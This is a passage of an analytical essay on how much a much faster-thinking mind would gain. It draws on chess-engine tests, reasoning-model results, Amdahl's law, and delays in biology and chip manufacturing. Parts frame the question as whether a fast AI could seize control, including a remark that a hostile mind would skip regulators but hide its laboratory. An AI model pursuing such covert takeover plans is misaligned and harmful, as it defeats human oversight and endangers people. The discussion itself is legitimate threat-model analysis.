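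The sums in the table are probably a little too high. Stockfish 9's first three doublings add up to 286 points, but a copy given eight times as much time from the start led by only 253. Still, a total close to 766 points is more than the gap between a good club player and a master.

The gains come per doubling because each further move an engine looks ahead multiplies the number of positions to consider. Doubling the time therefore adds a few moves of depth rather than doubling the depth. According to *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish project, Stockfish 17 examined about 630,000 positions to search to a depth of 20 half-moves from the starting position, and 6.3 million to reach 30. If planning in general works like this, raising the speedup factor k from 1,000 to 1 million helps no more than raising it from 1 to 1,000, and probably less, since each takes about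 ten doublings.

Part of the decline comes from how people measure it. Strong engines draw most of their games, and draws pull the Elo difference toward zero even if one side plays much better moves. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a forum member who tested the engine Gaviota reports that the gains shrink much less when draws are excluded. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, wrote that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed, but he gave no data.

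The Stockfish results suggest that whether longer thinking can replace better thinking depends on the starting position. Testers played Stockfish 14 against a fixed opponent, Stockfish 17 with 60 seconds per game, and raised the older engine's time from 240 to 480 seconds. It gained 12 points when the games began from fairly balanced positions and 42 when they began from lopsided ones, which produce fewer draws. So the extra time still improved the older engine's play, but in balanced games the improvement rarely changed the result. Control depends on the result, so a fast mind with much better plans may still not win if its opponents start from a position they can defend with ordinary play.

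The same tests show roughly how much longer thinking is needed to make up for worse thinking. Stockfish 17 is about three years newer than Stockfish 14 and uses its time better. In games of ten seconds a side, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long to play as well as Stockfish 17. In games of a minute a side, it needed about 16 times as long, though that figure involves some extrapolation, since it was still 46 points behind with eight times as long. Longer thinking can therefore replace better thinking here, but the multiple needed rises as both sides get more time. The tests compared two versions of one program, so they are not evidence that a beginner could match a world champion by thinking for 16 times as long.

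Memory matters too, as we might expect from Egan's notebook. A chess engine stores positions it has analyzed so that it doesn't have to analyze them again. Stockfish 15.1 lost 48 Elo points in games of a minute a side when it had one megabyte for this instead of 64. In games four times as long, it lost 95 points when it had one megabyte instead of 256. A person with a subjective century to think would presumably also need some way to keep track of what they had worked out in the first fifty years.

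There is less evidence about human players. In three samples of blitz tournaments, where players get less than 5% of the normal time, blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in overall chess skill. This suggests that quick recognition explains most of the difference between strong and weak players. But extra time could still help a lot, because if every player improved by 300 points at the slower pace, their order would stay the same. Measuring how much it helps would require giving one of two equal players more time, as engine testers do.

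### When language models reason for longer

Language models can also spend more time on a problem by writing a longer *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o1, the company's first reasoning model, did consistently better in competition mathematics when it used more computation per answer.

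A programming contest shows what more attempts can and can't do. OpenAI entered a specially trained version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it had ten hours for six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. It wrote 10,000 programs per problem and chose which to submit with the help of tests it had written. It scored 213 out of 600, about the middle of the field. Picking 50 programs per problem at random would have scored 156. When OpenAI later lifted the limit and submitted all 10,000, the score rose to 362, just above the gold medal threshold.

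The model had therefore written programs good enough for a gold medal but couldn't pick them out. The official judges' tests identified them, and the contest rules don't allow anyone 10,000 tries at those tests. A mind that spends a century producing plans could likewise have an excellent one among them and no way to recognize it without trying it out.

The successor model, o3, scored 396 points on the same problems within the limit of 50 submissions. It wrote only about a thousand programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. Better training raised the score more than allowing 200 times as many submissions had. o3 improved partly because it had learned to spend some of its time writing a simple, slow program and checking its faster one against it. o1 would not have acquired this better way of thinking just by running longer.

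More thinking sometimes makes answers worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested three small reasoning models on sets of mathematics problems by prompting them to wait and think more. Accuracy could fall as the chains of reasoning grew. Within a limit of 16,000 tokens, several separate chains gave about 22% more accuracy than one repeatedly extended chain. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) found that taking the shortest of several solutions is a good way to choose among them. It also compared pairs of solutions to the same problem and found that the texts grew less alike up to a certain point, then stayed the same distance apart. The paper interprets the stage after that point as *overthinking*, in which further tokens achieve much less.

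OpenAI picked the solutions with the most thinking behind them and the other team picked the shortest, and both did well. One possible explanation is that some chains are long because the model checked its work carefully, as o3 did, and others because it was lost. In any case, the small models of 2025 are a poor guide to when a leading model of late 2026 would stop gaining from longer thinking. Overthinking also doesn't have to hurt a mind that knows when to stop. It could keep its best answer and do something else with the remaining centuries, so at worst the extra time wouldn't help.

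### Steps that have to wait for other steps

Several short chains beat one long one in that experiment, which seems to favor more thinkers over faster ones. But some problems can only be solved with a longer chain. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so extra people would mostly have to wait.

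Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, makes the distinction precise. A computation can be modeled as a network of simple logical operations. The network's *width* is the number of operations that can happen at once, and its *depth* is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. A problem of size N is *parallel* if some network solves it with a width that grows no faster than a power of N and a depth that grows no faster than a power of log N. Otherwise, it is *inherently serial*. For an input of a million items, log N is about 20 (in base 2), so a parallel method might need a few hundred steps in sequence where a serial one needs a million.

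The standard example is the *circuit value problem*, which is to work out the output of a circuit of logic gates from its inputs. It is easy to work through the gates in order, but hard to see how to skip any. The problem is *P-complete*, which means that it is among the hardest to parallelize in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would yield one for every problem in P. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, and Liu and colleagues assume this without proving it. Another of their examples is predicting the motion of colliding balls, because billiard balls can be arranged to carry out any computation.

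Serial speed has its clearest advantage on problems where each step needs the result of the last. Suppose such a problem has a million steps, and each takes a person one minute. One person who never rested would finish in 1.9 years, and a million people working together would be no faster. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish in less than 17 hours.

It is unclear how often real problems look like this. The theory is about the worst case, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most of the instances that come up in practice, or get close enough to the right answer. They also argue that even grade-school math questions are serial, because the steps of a solution form a network much like a circuit. That seems right, but a word problem with five steps isn't much of an obstacle, and seriality only becomes important when the chain of steps is long.

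Experiments with language models support the theory in part. In *majority voting*, a common parallel method, a model answers the same question many times and the most frequent answer is chosen. Liu and colleagues cite results on four sets of mathematics problems in which longer chains of reasoning consistently beat voting for the same number of tokens. On graduate-level science questions, longer chains kept improving accuracy until the model reached its limit on text length, while the gains from voting leveled off.

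*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on carrying out long procedures, where every step builds on the last. Voting helped Gemma 3 only slightly, and much less than using the same number of tokens for a chain of thought. In *Let Me Think!* (2025), Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues proved that on certain problems about whether points in a network are connected, one long chain can do as much as exponentially many short ones.

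The evidence on mathematics conflicts, since *Does Thinking More always Help?* found that separate chains worked better there. Training may explain the difference. The mathematics results that Liu and colleagues cite come from a model trained to reason at a chosen length, whereas the small models had to continue after they would normally have stopped. If training is the reason, the benefit of extra time depends on whether a mind knows how to use it, and so on the quality of its thinking as well as its speed.

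In chess, searching in parallel helps almost as much as searching for longer. The Stockfish project compared eight processor threads with one thread that had eight times as long. At a minute a side, the eight threads gained 179 Elo points and the extra time gained 218, so the parallel search got about 82% of the benefit. The engine can search different lines of play at the same time, and only some of what it finds in one line changes what it should look at in another.

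On some problems, neither speed nor numbers help much. Outside P, the work can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a planner wants the best combination of a set of choices, and each additional choice doubles the work. If a person can handle 40 choices in a week, a mind with k = 1,000 can handle 50 in the same week, and a mind with k = 1 million can handle 60.

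## How long must a fast mind wait for the physical world?

Someone who has thought of the right experiment or an excellent plan still has to carry it out, and a large k doesn't make that go faster. How much calendar time a fast mind saves therefore depends on how much of its work is thinking and how much is waiting for cells to grow, machines to finish or officials to reply.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, gave this objection its usual name in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published in The Technium. He asks what would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared, and answers "not much". The scenario he attacks resembles the ending of *That Alien Message*, except that an AI solves protein folding within hours and has its first tiny machine about two days later. According to an essay promoting such ideas, even people could probably overcome the difficulties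 if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly calls this *thinkism*. It is a very pure form of the case for speed, since ordinary people would gain only more time.

Kelly replies that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to experiment on living things, which takes days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer model of a cell could run much faster than a real cell, but people would still have to check it against real cells, which would be no faster than before. Kelly does expect AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, but he denies that the discoveries would come within a day or a year.

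The futurist Michael Anissimov replied in *Think Twice* (2013) by asking how much data a conclusion requires. He gives cases in which people had everything they needed for centuries and nobody put it together. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell through one until the seventeenth century. So a lack of thought, rather than of data, sometimes delays progress. It is less clear that *more hours* of thought would have helped. Over two thousand years, the millions of people who lived with lenses had a great deal of time to think, but none of them had the idea of building a microscope.

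Anissimov also mentions a study in which half of the respondents recognized Napoleon from a picture 6 pixels wide and 7 high, which takes about 168 bits to specify. They needed so little information because they already knew what Napoleon looked like and only had to pick his face out of those they remembered. Someone who had never seen a portrait of him could not have done the same.

He also suggests speeding up experiments themselves by making them smaller, running them in parallel and choosing them better. One laboratory robot tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a liter of each. A physicist could drop a tiny diamond grain inside a miniature vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A weight takes 3.4 seconds to fall the tower's 56 meters, and a grain takes 14 milliseconds to fall one millimeter, so the smaller experiment is about 240 times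 faster. But cells don't divide any sooner in a smaller dish, and running 1,536 tests at once takes as long as running one. Anissimov thinks chemists could build reaction networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed. They would then face Kelly's question of how to find out whether the imitation is accurate.

His historical example of faster research is the Second World War, when he reckons innovation ran three or four times as fast as before. He attributes this to more money, more scientists, harder work and closer collaboration, and says an AI could use the same methods by gathering resources and making thousands or millions of copies of itself. He also expects a higher intelligence to learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. Most of these advantages don't come from thinking faster, so his argument applies to a much more capable AI than the one competent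 adult with a large k, and even the wartime speedup he describes is far short of a million.

### How much time can faster thinking save?

On their page at If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the limit with a three-hour trip to the grocery store, two hours of which are spent on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times faster. With an infinitely fast car, it would still take an hour.

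The general rule is *Amdahl's law*, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in an argument about processors. Suppose thinking takes up a share p of a project and waiting takes up the rest. If the thinking goes k times faster and the waiting stays the same, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k).

As k grows, p/k shrinks toward zero, so S approaches 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it.

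If a 1,000-day project consists of 600 days of thinking and 400 of waiting, then p = 0.6, and faster thinking alone cannot make the project more than 2.5 times faster. The table also shows the result of redesigning the project to need less waiting.

| Speedup factor (k) | 400 days of waiting | 100 days of waiting | 10 days of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 days (1×) | 700 days (1.4×) | 610 days (1.6×) |
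| 10 | 460 days (2.2×) | 160 days (6.3×) | 70 days (14×) |
| 1,000 | 401 days (2.5×) | 101 days (9.9×) | 11 days (94×) |
| 1 million | 400 days (2.5×) | 100 days (10×) | 10 days (100×) |

*Total length of a project with 600 days of thinking, and how much faster it is than the original 1,000 days.*

Raising k from 10 to a million saves 60 days if the waiting stays at 400 days. Cutting the waiting to 100 days saves 300 days. Beyond k = 10 or so, a fast mind therefore gains much more by waiting less than by thinking faster.

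A fast mind also has time to look for ways to reduce the waiting. At k = 1,000, it can spend nearly three subjective years replanning the project in one calendar day, which is worthwhile if the new plan saves two days of waiting. No human team would spend three years looking for a way to save two days, so human projects probably include a lot of waiting that people could have avoided but had no reason to. Amdahl's law is correct as arithmetic, but the value of p for a project that people designed may be a poor guide to its value once a fast mind has replanned the project.

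Some waits are harder to remove because they come one after another. If each version of a design depends on the test results of the version before, and a test takes 12 weeks, then testing ten versions takes 120 weeks, or 2.3 years, however fast the mind thinks. Testing a thousand variants in each round shortens the wait only if it reduces the number of rounds.

### A year inside for every day outside

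In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers a sealed room from the anime series Dragon Ball Z in which two people live through a year while one day passes outside, so k = 365. He finds few real-world uses for it, and none that would change the world much.

The main trouble is that the occupants age. Someone who spends twelve years in the room earning doctorates comes out twelve days later and twelve years older, having lived in what amounts to a prison. Nothing, including messages, can enter or leave during the year, so a researcher whose hard drive fails or who needs a reply to an email may have to wait until the door opens. With nobody outside to criticize their work, the occupants can easily waste months on a mistake. Amdahl's law also applies to whatever they bring out. If Google shut its Android programmers in the room, they would emerge the next day with a year's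 worth of improvements, but other people would then have to test, review and distribute them at the usual pace. Gwern expects the room to be useful mainly in races where a head start is worth millions, such as financial research at a hedge fund.

Gwern then compares the room with a brain emulation running at the same speed, and finds that the emulation has four advantages. It can communicate with the outside world at any time. A web page that loads in one second would take six subjective minutes, which is tedious but far better than waiting a year, and the emulation can switch to another task in the meantime or slow itself down. It relies on existing power plants and chip factories, so it doesn't need its own stores. It can also acquire resources and change itself in ways that people cannot. And it doesn't age, so it could earn twelve doctorates without using up its best years. He suspects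 that people who see little advantage in a speedup are picturing the room rather than an emulation.

He is right that these differences matter, but they mostly remove the drawbacks of being fast, and they don't shorten any wait in the outside world. They let a mind with a hundred projects think about one while it waits for results from the other ninety-nine. Each project takes as long as before, but many more finish per year if there are enough laboratories to run them. That would be a large advantage in science generally, but it helps less if winning depends on finishing one particular project before people react.

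In one respect the room is better than the emulation, because it speeds up everything inside it. Cheese would ripen there in days, and a twenty-year study of aging in monkeys would take twenty days. An emulation speeds up only its own thinking, so any monkeys it studied would still age at the normal rate. Most of Kelly's examples are processes like these, which faster thinking would not speed up.

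### How long physical processes take

Biology involves some of the longest waits. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives estimates from his earlier work as a biologist. Growing bacteria or other cells, or running a chemical reaction, can take days or weeks, and he sees no obvious way to speed this up. Experiments on animals can take months, and experiments on people often take years.

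New drugs take an average of about 10.5 years to go from the first human trial to approval, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, which uses data from 2011 to 2020. The three phases of trials take 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, and regulatory review takes another 1.3. Some drugs take much less time. For rare-disease drugs, *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found a typical time of 7.2 years from the first trial to the application for approval, but adagrasib took only 2.9. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

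Trials take long partly because most drugs don't work very well. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Better ideas for drugs can therefore shorten trials, even though patients' bodies don't respond to treatment any faster.

Computer chips matter here because a fast mind might want more hardware. According to the trade site EMSNow, making a finished wafer, the disk of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, takes an average of 12 weeks, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. A wafer can go through 1,400 steps. Over 20 weeks, that averages 2.4 hours per step, including any time the wafer spends between machines. A finished chip can take up to 26 weeks, and raising a new process to full production takes around 24 more weeks.

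This assumes the factory already exists. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, examined about 635 chip factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, 682 days passed between the start of construction and the start of production, not counting permits and other preparation. *Increasing Chip Production* (SIA, 2022), a leaflet from the American semiconductor industry's trade association, gives a similar average of 18 to 24 months.

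| Process | Calendar time | Subjective time at k = 50 | Subjective time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells for a week | 7 days | 50 weeks | 19 years |
| Making an average wafer | 12 weeks | 11.5 years | 230 years |
| Building an average chip factory | 682 days | 93 years | 1,900 years |
| Taking a drug from first human trial to approval | 10.5 years | 525 years | 10,500 years |

*How long typical physical processes would seem to a fast mind.*

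The factory figures also vary a good deal from place to place. VerWey found an average of 584 days in Japan and 736 in the Americas. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Semiconductor Digest reports an industry speaker's estimate that a factory in the United States takes 38 months from permitting and design to the first wafers. He gave the example of a very large factory in Taiwan that took about 20 months. Some of the growth in the United States may come from more complicated factories. But physical steps such as setting concrete take as long in Taiwan as in Arizona, so a large part of the wait must come from regulation, organization and experience.

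Thinking faster would not remove most of that part, even though it isn't physical, because it consists largely of waiting for people. A fast mind could complete a flawless permit application in minutes, but an official would still read it at ordinary human speed (k = 1). Builders in Taiwan are quick partly because they have built many factories. A mind that wanted a factory in Arizona by next year could not give its builders that experience by thinking.

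### Fast bodies and slow computers

If ordinary equipment is too slow, a fast mind might try to move it faster, but the forces and power needed rise steeply with speed. Suppose a robot arm follows the same path in 1/k of the time. Every part moves k times as fast, and because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, it rises by a factor of k². Each part must also reach k times the speed in 1/k of the time, so its acceleration, and the force needed to produce it, rise by a factor of k² as well. The motors have to deliver k² times the energy in 1/k of the time, which takes k³ times the power.

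Robot engineers run into this problem at much smaller speedups. *FACTO* (2026), a method for planning the movements of robot arms, finds a path and then works out how quickly the arm can follow it. The torque, or turning force, needed to hold the arm up is the same at any speed, but the torque needed to move it along the path is proportional to 1/T², where T is the time taken. If the total exceeds what the motors can supply, the program increases T until it no longer does. A motor with four times as much torque left over after holding up the arm can therefore make the movement only twice as fast.

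A hand that moves a one-kilogram object at one meter per second gives it half a joule of energy. Moving the object 100 times as fast (k = 100) would take 5,000 joules. At k = 1,000, the object would travel at about three times the speed of sound with the energy of 120 grams of TNT, and an ordinary arm would break long before reaching that speed.

The easier solution, which Bostrom suggested, is a smaller body. An arm k times shorter can complete the same motion in 1/k of the time without its tip moving any faster. The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog Overcoming Bias that useful reaction times depend on how quickly a body naturally swings back and forth. Human limbs do this in a fraction of a second, which is about how fast people react, and quicker reactions would usually not be worth the resources they required. In *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of brain emulations, he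 accordingly gives faster emulations proportionally smaller bodies. At k = 1,000, the body would be less than two millimeters tall. It could do delicate work very quickly but would be little use for heavy work such as lifting steel beams.

Computers don't speed up along with the mind either, even though a digital mind can use them without a body. At k = 1,000, a program that takes ten minutes to compile takes a week of subjective time. A three-gigahertz processor seems to run at three megahertz, about the speed of a home computer in the early 1980s. A message to the far side of the Earth takes at least two subjective minutes to get a reply. Amodei says that even AI systems running at only 10 to 100 times human speed may have to wait for the software they use as well as for the physical world.

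These waits are short in calendar time, and a fast mind could rewrite slow software, but even its digital work would not be instant. If each run of a program took a week, a programmer who normally fixes errors by running it after every small change would probably check the code by hand first, as programmers did when they had to queue for a shared computer.

### Replacing experiments with thought

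Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast mind to make the same kind of adjustment with physical experiments, and they give space probes as an example of people already doing so. Software engineers test constantly because testing a change costs almost nothing. A probe is expensive and can't be retrieved, so engineers work hard to get it right before launch and give it general-purpose instruments that can run experiments nobody had thought of yet. If thinking took thousands of times less calendar time, it would make sense to plan every experiment the way engineers plan a space probe.

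They describe several ways to do this. Sometimes existing observations already contain the answer, or a simulation can supply it, as when an AI learns to control a robot in a simulated world. Sometimes a quicker test is just as reliable. If it is less reliable, one can run many copies at once and average the results. If the errors are independent, averaging n tests divides the error by the square root of n, so a hundred one-week tests can match a year-long test that is ten times as precise. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the tests share, however. For example, repeating a drug study in mice a hundred times doesn't correct for differences between mice and humans.

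Another method is to run a more complicated test and spend more thought on interpreting the result. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. A researcher could test half the compounds together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, finding the right one in ten weeks. Or she could number the compounds in binary and test ten mixtures at once, one for each binary digit, each containing the compounds with a 1 in that place. After one week, the pattern of results would give the number of the right compound. Both methods use ten tests, and the second needs only a little more planning. The second works less well if several compounds are active or interfere with each other, and more thinking would help in interpreting those results.

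If Anyone Builds It also suggests building faster instruments. Instead of ordering drugs one at a time, a mind might order a single bacterium that can produce every drug it wants to try. It might also design a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, without a laboratory worker as intermediary. These inventions would remove a lot of human delay, but they are substantial, and the mind would first have to develop them using ordinary laboratories.

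The last method is to skip the test and build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers programmed the GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not. This works well for one uncertainty, but ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties have 1,024 possible combinations. A single design can cover them all only if each uncertainty can have its own switch, like the one between the two clocks.

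Their main historical example of removing bottlenecks is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It came in $300 million under budget, and improved methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. But the project still took 13 years, only about 13% less than planned, because people spent most of that time making such fast progress possible. A fast mind might have thought of the better methods sooner, but somebody would still have had to build and test the machines.

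### What Einstein could have skipped

The other example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody tested the theory on new data for eight years, until astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919. They argue that the wait didn't delay real progress, because the theory already explained a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, and careful thinkers could tell from this that it was right. They add that scientists insist on new predictions partly to guard against hindsight and cheating, and that a better reasoner would not need this safeguard.

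The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight. His completed theory of 1915 doubled that figure, so he corrected his own prediction before anybody had measured the effect. This supports their case rather well. It is a much weaker case for speed, because Einstein wasn't an ordinary physicist with extra time. He made the correction without a new observation, but he still relied on earlier ones, including the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had spent a very long time measuring.

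titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, presses this point against a stronger claim in *That Alien Message*. Yudkowsky had written there that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. titotal agrees that the first few frames would be very informative. They might be enough to work out that there are solid objects in three-dimensional space and that they accelerate. But the next frames add less and less. Once it is clear that apples accelerate at a constant rate, frame 2,001 has almost nothing to add to the first 2,000.

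The webcam can't show that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a meter apart pull on each other so weakly that each would move about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but correcting it helps the other side only a little. A light breeze pushes several billion times harder. In the video, the apples fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory. The viewer could explain the fall by a constant force from the ground, or by supposing that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Both explanations are simpler than an invisible mass 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

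Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s. He used a ball of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance inside an enclosure that kept out even slight drafts. More video of falling apples would not replace this deliberate experiment, because an observer has to separate one cause from the others to learn about it.

An AI that can read the internet can look up gravity instead of having to discover it, and titotal accepts that a real AI would be far less constrained than the one with the webcam. The argument still applies to anything nobody has measured yet, such as how a new molecule behaves in a human body or how a particular company's computers are set up. How much this hinders a fast mind depends on how many such facts its plan requires.

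### How far can simulation go?

A simulation needs the same facts. titotal points out that one could model a blade of grass as a flexible sheet, but a photograph would not give its density or show the internal structure that keeps it upright. The model could match the photograph and still wrongly predict how the blade would respond to something new.

Knowing all the facts may not be enough either, because calculating their consequences can take too long. The exact quantum equation for the electrons in a material involves a value for every combination of their positions. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, and a grid with ten points in each direction gives 10^84 values for those electrons, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, and the more accurate ones usually take more computation. For a property called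 the band gap, which determines the color of an LED, the computation grows with the cube of the number of electrons in a common quick method and with the fourth power in a more accurate one. If a computer takes a minute to treat 100 electrons by the quick method and 100 minutes by the accurate one, then 1,000 electrons take 17 hours by the quick method and almost two years by the accurate one. For 10,000 electrons, the accurate method takes 19,000 years. Even the accurate method has missed the measured band gap by around 10% for some simple crystals.

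A faster mind doesn't make the computer faster, so at k = 1,000 the mind would experience the two-year calculation as taking nearly two thousand years. It could use that time to look for a better approximation, and nobody knows how good approximations can get. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, is an encouraging example. Amodei notes that it did much better than decades of careful physical modeling, so part of the scenario Kelly dismissed has come true without a superintelligence. AlphaFold replaced a great many further experiments, but it did so by learning from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

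### What limits the returns to intelligence?

Amodei takes a position between Kelly and the people Kelly criticizes. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, more pilots are of little use. In the same way, he asks what else is necessary when intelligence is plentiful, and suggests five limiting factors:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones.
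- *Need for data.* Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. This is Kelly's collider again.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Some systems are too chaotic for anybody to predict far ahead.
- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, habits and governments rule out or delay many things that would work technically.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for instance, and computation takes a minimum amount of energy.

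In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast useful for only about ten more days, because 2^10 is about a thousand. Measuring them a million times more precisely adds about twenty days. Thinking longer about the same measurements doesn't make them more precise, so a fast mind trying to forecast such a system would need better instruments before it needed more time to think.

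The human constraints are different for a mind trying to take control. Amodei is writing about AI that respects laws and doesn't harm people. A hostile mind would not apply for approval before testing something dangerous, so the 1.3 years a regulator spends on a drug wouldn't delay it. But it would have to hide its work, and keeping a laboratory secret also causes delays.

Amodei expects most of these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around them. For example, better experiments on cells might replace some experiments on animals. He also thinks a shortage of ideas holds back biology more than most biologists suppose. Researchers had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that about one discovery of this importance occurs each year, and that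 together they drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks many of them don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

He forecasts that powerful AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. He is open to a thousand years of progress in the same period, but very skeptical of a hundred years in one, since too many experiments and pieces of equipment would have to work the first time. He is describing an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs at 10 to 100 times human speed and has millions of copies, so we should expect less progress from a single mind of ordinary ability.

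We can use Amdahl's law to calculate how much waiting the forecast allows. If speed alone produced the tenfold acceleration, waiting would make up about 9% of the original schedule at k = 100. At k = 10 there would be no waiting at all, which can't be right for biology, so the copies and the extra intelligence would have to contribute. In the worked example, where waiting took up 40% of the schedule, speed gave at most a factor of 2.5. Whether waiting takes up 9% or 40% of the schedule matters more than whether the speedup is a thousandfold or a millionfold, and we need records of actual research to determine the share.

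## How much has faster thinking sped up research so far?

AI research should be one of the first fields to benefit from faster thinking. The companies that build fast models also use them, and their experiments run on computers, so they don't have to wait for cells to divide as biologists do. But the experiments need a lot of computing power, and thinking faster doesn't give researchers more of it.

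### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the possible gain by comparing three invented companies. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's working time, a fifth of its staff and nobody of above-median ability. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, all of them AIs that work 50 times as fast as people and are as good as the best human researchers.

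| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | World's 100 best |
| Chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

*Each company has 10 million chip-years of computing in total. AutomatedCorp's 50 years are subjective and fit into one calendar year, so the same computing is spread more thinly over them.*

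Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. AutomatedCorp's labor advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects little gain has to explain why extra speed would stop helping just above the speed at which human researchers happen to work. Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do. They could conclude that thinking at our speed would hardly help them, and they would presumably be wrong.

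Such a turning point could exist if companies have already balanced their spending on staff and chips. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water ruins the crop but a hundred times as much adds little. He doubts that AI research is in this position, because the computing it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years and still helps.

A better objection comes from a commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, who argues that nobody at SlowCorp would know what to do with 625,000 chips each, and that an ordinary training run takes longer than the week they have. Researchers develop habits that suit the ratio of labor to computing they are used to, and they had years to adjust to the ten-million-fold growth. A company that had always been this short of labor would have automated more of its tests and designed training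 runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter finds it very hard to say by how much.

This removes much of the support for the figure of 10, since part of SlowCorp's trouble comes from the sudden change rather than the shortage of labor. But it doesn't show that AutomatedCorp would gain little, because its staff could also change their habits over 50 subjective years.

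Even if 20 is right, speed accounts for only part of it. Greenblatt's factor of 50 includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock and something for better coordination, so k is at most about 17, which is within the present range. He counts having 50 times as many staff as only about 3 times as much labor, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. Greater ability also accounts for part of the 20. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. NormalCorp already has some excellent people, so it would gain less, but even a threefold gain from ability would leave a factor of only about seven for speed and numbers together.

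Forethought, a research group, also published interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a similar case (*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, 2025). In this hypothetical case, each employee gets 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much labor. The interviewees guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power.

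### How far can thinking replace experiments?

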